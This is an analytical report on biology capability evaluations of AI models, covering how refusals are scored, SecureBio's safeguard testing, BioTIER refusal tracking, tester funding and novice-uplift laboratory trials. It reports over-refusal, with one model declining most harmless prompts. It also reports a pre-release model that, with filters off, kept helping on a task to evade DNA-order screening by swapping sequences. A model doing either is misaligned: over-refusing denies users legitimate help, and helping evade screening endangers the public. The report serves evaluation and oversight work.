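A tester can count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave it out, or count it as a right answer. Counting refusals as wrong measures how much of the test the product will help with. SecureBio estimates the model's knowledge with the refusal-corrected score, which leaves refusals out. OpenAI counts refusals as right to get an upper bound, on the assumption that a model might have answered every refused question correctly.

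An invented example shows how much these can differ. A test has 50 mild questions and 150 harder, hazardous ones. Model A answers every question and gets 40 mild and 75 hazardous ones right. Model B would get only 35 and 60 right without safeguards, but the released version refuses every hazardous question.

| How the tester counts refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 57.5% | 17.5% |
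| Left out | 57.5% | 70% |
| As right | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| True ability, with no refusals | 57.5% | 47.5% |

None of the three methods recovers Model B's true ability. Leaving out refusals makes B look better than A, because B's score then comes entirely from the mild questions. If the tester compares the models only on the 50 questions that both answered, A leads by 80% to 70%. That ranks the models correctly but doesn't measure their ability on the hazardous questions, which matter most. If the hazardous questions had been the easier ones, the refusal-corrected score would have understated B's ability instead.

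The order of real models also depends on how refusals are scored. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had refusal-corrected scores of 56.2% and 57.2%, above GPT-5.5's 53.2%. But those two models each refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals were counted as wrong, they would score about 47% and 48%, below GPT-5.5 at about 51%.

One of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also turns on the choice.

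| OpenAI's test | Refusals as wrong | Refusals as right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeds two of the four thresholds when refusals count as wrong, and three under OpenAI's method. OpenAI's method is the more cautious choice for a safety decision because it errs towards finding danger. But it is an odd measure of progress, because a model's score rises when the model becomes more reluctant to answer. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training.

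OpenAI's and SecureBio's VCT results also roughly agree. The gap between 55.8% and 63.1% implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Without those questions, its score is about 60%, close to SecureBio's 57.8% for a pre-release version.

OpenAI then released GPT-Rosalind-6, which allows a rare check on these methods because it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. OpenAI offers it only to approved life-science organisations. Infobae reports that the model scored 78.3% on the tacit knowledge test with refusals counted as wrong and 85.0% with them counted as right.

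The test has 60 questions, so the percentages can be converted into counts. Astra got 38 right and refused 16, while Rosalind got 47 right and refused 4. If the two models did equally well on the questions that both answered, Rosalind got 9 of the 12 extra questions right, or 75%, compared with Astra's 86% on the questions it answered (38 of 44). The refused questions may therefore have been slightly harder, which would make the refusal-corrected score a little too high and OpenAI's upper bound of 90% even more so, but twelve questions are too few to be sure. It is more certain that Astra could have correctly answered many of the questions it refused, because the same weights produced nine more correct answers when the model refused less often.

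It is also not always clear what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's protein design test, GPT-5.5 often said it could not help, then offered a supposedly safer alternative that solved part of the original task. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points. A refusal-corrected score excludes those answers, although a user could have read them.

Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of these problems, but it requires the developer's cooperation, and that version may be less capable, as GPT-5's seems to have been. In its plan for a working group on biology evaluations, NTI (2026) treats a result as describing a whole system, including its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards. On that view, the 17.5% and the 47.5% in the example are both correct, but they describe different systems.

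### What early access changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested the model's trained refusals and OpenAI's separate filters on a task in which a model is told to get round the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused this task every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the time. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this only a partial protection because the same approach might work for the dangerous sequence.

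A week after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off.

Every version with its full protections on had always refused the task, so ordinary customers would probably not have received this help even without the fix. The fix restored the model's own refusals, a second layer of protection that matters when someone gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer.

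Post-release benchmarking could not have found the fault, because an outsider testing the public product would have seen a 100% refusal rate both before and after the fix. SecureBio found the fault because OpenAI let it test the model with one layer removed.

SecureBio measured the improvement on the same task that had revealed the fault, so the result does not show how far the repair extends. A model can learn to refuse one kind of request while still answering similar ones. OpenAI did report wider changes in the system card, quoted by thezvi, where it said it had adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusals of high-risk requests after seeing the models become easier to jailbreak.

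### The dashboard and refusals after release

SecureBio announced a public dashboard of its results in June 2026. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies, on over a dozen measures. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records a grant of $18,550 towards it, recommended by Open Philanthropy. SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model, so its results avoid the doubts about format that surround Grok's published VCT scores. The dashboard combines the biology tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Readers can use it to check whether a company's safeguards match its models' ability in biology, for which Epoch's index gave only indirect evidence.

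Identical settings do not solve the problem of refusals, because the companies' safeguards differ and change over time. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how SecureBio now measures these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that biologists wrote and sorted by risk. Each model gets two scores, one for the share of hazardous prompts it refuses and one for the share of harmless or borderline prompts it answers, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first but zero on the second.

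| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between two runs for the BioTIER paper | From 46% to 74% | Held steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | From 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | From 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly |

In each case, SecureBio traced the change to filters around the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first declined hazardous prompts in its own words, but later almost all of its refusals came from a filter. A new model's system card describes its safeguards at or just before launch, so a customer reading Grok 4.7's launch results in November could have had too favourable a picture. The change to Claude Opus 5.5 helped users, because the model answered many more ordinary questions and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones.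 Anthropic confirmed in general terms that it had been reducing mistaken blocks.

Before that improvement, Opus 5.5 declined almost two-thirds of the harmless and borderline prompts. Anyone who ran a biology benchmark on the public version in October would have had to discard many answers, though probably fewer a week later. A released model's refusal-corrected score can therefore depend on the test date even if the model itself is unchanged.

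After OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, SecureBio tested it on BioTIER and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology and describes its safeguards as the company's most robust yet. That description can be consistent with SecureBio's result, because OpenAI was comparing the safeguards with its own earlier ones, while SecureBio was comparing the model with competitors. BioTIER doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against a determined attacker.

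### Who pays SecureBio

SecureBio does business with the companies whose models it tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it licenses its tests to several leading developers and has carried out major evaluation projects with them. It has also received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share in one for the EU's AI Office. According to Mueller, the Forum supported the creation of the VCT. Industry money therefore helped pay for the test that outsiders used to question OpenAI's rating of o3, much as OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

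SecureBio also supplied lists of dangerous topics and other data that developers used to filter the training material of several leading models. If it later tests one of those models for hazardous knowledge, it is partly judging its own work, because finding little would also mean that its filter worked.

These ties create opposing incentives. A paying developer would usually prefer a reassuring result. But an organisation that raises money to reduce biological risk has some reason to find that the risk is large, and its filters and tests are worth more if developers are worried.

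In reply, SecureBio points to published principles. It never accepts payment that depends on its results, and it discloses in each public report whether the developer paid. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects the conclusions.

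Other rules protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A model that had trained on leaked questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they cannot work on individual questions. It also excludes its protein design test from its open licensing.

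Many of these rules come from AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, and what a report must disclose. SecureBio belongs to the Forum, helped write AEF-1, and reviewed its own compliance for GPT-6.2 Astra. This self-review is useful because readers can compare the report with a fixed list, but it is weaker than an audit by someone with no stake in the result.

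The principles also don't remove SecureBio's dependence on invitations. OpenAI decides who sees its models before release, and it might not invite back a tester that embarrassed it. That can encourage testers to be tactful even if they aren't paid.

SecureBio's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It published an unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals while OpenAI was selling access to the model. Its finding on GPT-6.2 Astra is a weaker test of independence, because OpenAI had already fixed the fault when SecureBio wrote about it, and the account reflects well on both organisations. SecureBio aims to publish alongside the developer so that nobody takes its findings out of context, but its post on GPT-6.2 Astra came out 15 days after the model.

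Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. A tester would then not depend on a fee from the company it was assessing. The companies would still pay collectively, and the plan would do more for independence if someone other than the Forum chose the testers. The plan would also need to guarantee testers access, since funding alone would not have let SecureBio switch off GPT-6.2 Astra's filters.

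## Trials with novices: whether benchmark scores predict real help

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds concern what people can do with a model, while tests such as the VCT measure only which questions a model can answer. In two studies from February 2026, researchers measured how well novices performed with models from mid-2025. In a laboratory, people with AI models were no more likely than people with only the internet to complete the core steps of making a harmless virus. On biology problems at a computer, people with models got more than three times as many answers right as people without them. The laboratory result is closer to what the thresholds describe. It somewhat supports OpenAI's rating of o3, but it is too imprecise to show that the later precautionary ratings were unnecessary.

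### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods and randomly divided them into two groups. The first group, of 76, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The second group had o3 from the first day and GPT-5 from 7 August.

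The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group. This makes the comparison unusually relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, whose baseline is the tools available in 2021. But some participants probably knew less than the novices the threshold describes, who have a basic relevant technical background. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects, about a third from other technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

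All participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no laboratory instructions and no technical help from staff. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Hong and colleagues set five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA into plasmids, and producing a virus. Together, these three model how someone would make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial cannot replicate on its own and is generally easier to make than influenza. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

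| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The bottom row shows Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome. Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, compared with four in the group with models.

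The models seem to have helped most with cell culture. The group with models succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 62.5%). That result could be luck, because the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for how many they made.

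They also broke the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five, so an early lead carries over into later steps. Still, it suggests that the models helped people get started and get further, even if they did not finish.

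The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also supported the creation of the VCT, was one of the study's three funders. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped with the design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and blind assessment made it hard for anyone to bias the results.

### What nine successes can and cannot exclude

There were only nine successes in total, so one more success in the group with models would have tied the two groups, and two more would have put that group ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models greatly reducing the success rate, not changing it, or more than doubling it.

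Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. In both sets of figures, models slightly more than double the success rate, and the interval does not exclude an effect of that size.

The prediction looks much worse when uplift is measured as the increase in the percentage of novices who succeed. The forecasters expected an increase of 15 percentage points, but a standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the plausible maximum at about seven points. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says which measure of uplift should count. A developer could report either that these models might more than double a novice's chance of success or that they would help at most about one more novice in 14 succeed, and both statements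 would fit the data.

The researchers calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. But a statistically insignificant result can still be informative. These counts are about two and a half times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the success rate, and about seven times as likely as if they triple it. This comparison uses the underlying success rate that best fits each case. If no effect and a doubling were the only two possibilities, a reader who had thought them equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 28%.

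Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% chance that the effect is positive. The interval for the whole core sequence has the same upper end by coincidence. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, though other versions of the model produced similar results.

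The pooled model's estimate for the whole core sequence is a 1.32-fold gain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is slightly below its estimate of 1.42 for one task. If three tasks were independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would nearly triple the chance of completing them all, but success in the trial was concentrated in the same people. In the internet group, 12% produced the virus and 18% joined DNA. About 2% would have done both if the two were unrelated, but 6.6% did both and also managed cell culture.

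Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes "with some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect. That conclusion is fair if "large" means a tripling or more.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices who worked only on screen. Most of the researchers were from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, which wrote several of the tests. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between problems with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer coding task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic had released it,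 Claude Opus 4.

Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5.

| Test | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
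| DNA design by programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices using AI models scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than the average virologist, who scored 22%. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

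A model working alone usually did better than a novice working with one. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the assisted novices' score. In SecureBio's April 2025 results, o3 alone scored 43.8% on the VCT. The novices often checked the models' answers or compared several models, but they could not reliably tell which answer was right. Those who said they were 100% confident were correct only about 45% of the time.

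The study's written results depend on ten people, everyone knew whether they had AI help, and a few participants found published questions online. These weaknesses could have changed the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to have created a gap as wide as the one on the VCT.

### Why the two studies gave different answers

Both studies used models from the same few months, so progress in AI does not explain the difference. Safeguards do not explain it either, because the laboratory participants had models without safety filters and nearly 90% of the assisted participants in the computer study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

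A simpler explanation is that on a written test, the novice can score a point by copying the model's answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice again.

The experts who wrote the VCT questions had also picked out the relevant details for the people in the computer study. A beginner looking at dying cells, by contrast, may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts therefore overstate how much novices benefit.

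Internet access was also a much weaker baseline on some of the tests. SecureBio had kept only VCT questions that non-experts could not answer with a web search. The internet group was therefore bound to score badly on them, which inflates the apparent advantage of AI. People have filmed many laboratory skills, however, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

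The one test on which models gave no advantage, long-form virology, fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper behind the task, so nobody had to find it. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The VCT overstates what a novice can get from a model, even before any laboratory work begins. On that test, o3 scored about twice as high as virologists, while novices using models scored only slightly higher than virologists. In the laboratory, novices with similar models gained no clear advantage on the full sequence of tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott had feared that companies' thresholds for concern were too high to catch a dangerous model. These results suggest a different problem, that a model's own score poorly predicts how well a novice will do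 with its help.

### Wrong advice as well as inexperienced hands

The conversation records from the laboratory trial suggest that the models' advice was often bad, so the novices may have lacked correct instructions as well as the skill to follow them. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti of METR, told a journalist that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

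In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at the same records. They focused on a design choice that participants had to make before joining the DNA. That choice requires no manual skill, so a good model should be able to get it right.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four others used the right materials with an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 21% of that larger group succeeded, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right.

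Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift.

That is plausible, but the recount only shows why people with models failed. It doesn't show that the internet group did better at the same choice, and Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The 41% is also probably too high for the average novice, because people who got the design right may have been more capable in general.

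A rough calculation suggests how much difference better advice on this one choice might make. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable design and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. That is a 1.75-fold gain on one task, under assumptions that favour the model. Newer models might also help with the practical steps or get more people started, but nobody can tell from conversations with older models whether they would.

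Better models would also not necessarily make novices better at using them. In the laboratory trial, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see the models as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

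### Skill and equipment as the real barriers

Many sceptics argue that making a pathogen depends on practical skill and expert judgment, which written advice cannot supply. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. The trial gives this view some support, because 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence even though everything in the laboratory was supplied for them.

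SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

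Their evidence includes the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living systems. Most of those students had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could do alone. The trial supports their case better. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Five people completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks with no AI, instructions or teacher.

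This is a good argument against treating inexperience as a safeguard, but a weaker one for rating a model High, because OpenAI's definition concerns how much the model adds. If beginners can learn the basic skills from videos, AI has less to add. Substantial uplift would then have to come from help with harder tasks, such as working out why an experiment failed. The VCT tests that skill, and the novices in the trial do not seem to have got much help with it.

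The trial cannot settle the separate objection about equipment, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials. They also split the work into separate exercises. A real attacker would have to find and pay for everything and combine the steps, so the trial's success rates are probably too high for someone starting from nothing. Ho and Berg had noted, however, that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

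Leaving out this stage could also hide some of the help that models give. In Anthropic's written trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet on plans for acquiring a weapon. That is close to the upper end of the range for the laboratory work. A model might help a novice more with planning than with experiments. If so, a trial that starts with a stocked laboratory would miss the more useful part. But writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out.

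### Where benchmarks stand among other evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* explains why SecureBio keeps producing benchmark scores even though they only loosely predict real help. It ranks four kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, tests of models are stronger, and trials that measure people's success in real laboratories are stronger still. Actual attacks or near misses would be the strongest, though even then it could be hard to prove that AI had made the difference.

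SecureBio concedes that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". It defends benchmarks partly on cost. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to repeat on a new model, while a large trial costs millions. SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only one so far to be large enough, but even that trial was too small given the success rates it found. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the reliability Hong and colleagues had planned for would take about 700 participants, more than four times as many as took part.

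Trial results also go out of date quickly. When Hong and colleagues published theirs, the newest model their participants had used was six months old. A benchmark can fill the gap between trials, but only if someone has shown that its scores rise and fall with people's success. SecureBio hopes to find such tests, which it calls "correlates of uplift", by tracing participants' failures to specific mistakes by the models and testing newer models for the same mistakes. The reanalysis with RAND is a first attempt, but establishing a correlation would still require at least one more large trial with better models.

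SecureBio's other defence is that low scores can rule out a danger, but this no longer applies to the leading models, which beat experts on most of the tests.

SecureBio also warns that people may read a trial with no clear effect as proof of safety when its design could not detect the risk. This warning applies to the core sequence here. But if people could dismiss every null result this way, no trial could reassure anyone. Researchers and developers could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them and recruiting enough people to detect it.

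### What the trial means for OpenAI's ratings

The trial makes it more likely that OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. It began ten weeks after that rating, and participants could use o3 and its main competitors without filters from the first day. If outscoring most virologists on a written test meant that a model could greatly help novices in practice, the main result should have shown some sign of it. This weakens the case of critics who treated the VCT score as evidence of such help.

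OpenAI did not have this evidence in April 2025, and it never published reasoning that the trial could confirm. The trial also does not rule out a doubling of a small chance of success, which might count as "meaningful" help. Participants could switch between models whenever they liked, so there is no separate result for o3. They were also ordinary users, while OpenAI's framework concerns what a determined attacker could extract. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

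The later precautionary ratings of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are easier to defend, because OpenAI never claimed to have definitive evidence for them. To undercut the precaution, a trial would have to show that any benefit was too small to matter, and this trial's interval extends to 2.6 times the unaided success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about these two models. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models they provided, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last twelve of the 39 sessions.

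Ho and Berg's June 2025 conclusion that the danger was neither shown nor ruled out therefore still holds for the models of that summer, although a very large effect now looks unlikely. The result is harder to extend to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says without qualification meets the High threshold. That model scores well above o3 on the VCT, and the reanalysis suggests that models of its generation give better advice. But OpenAI is now claiming that the model can help novices, and the most direct test of that claim would be a laboratory trial of GPT-6.2 Astra itself.
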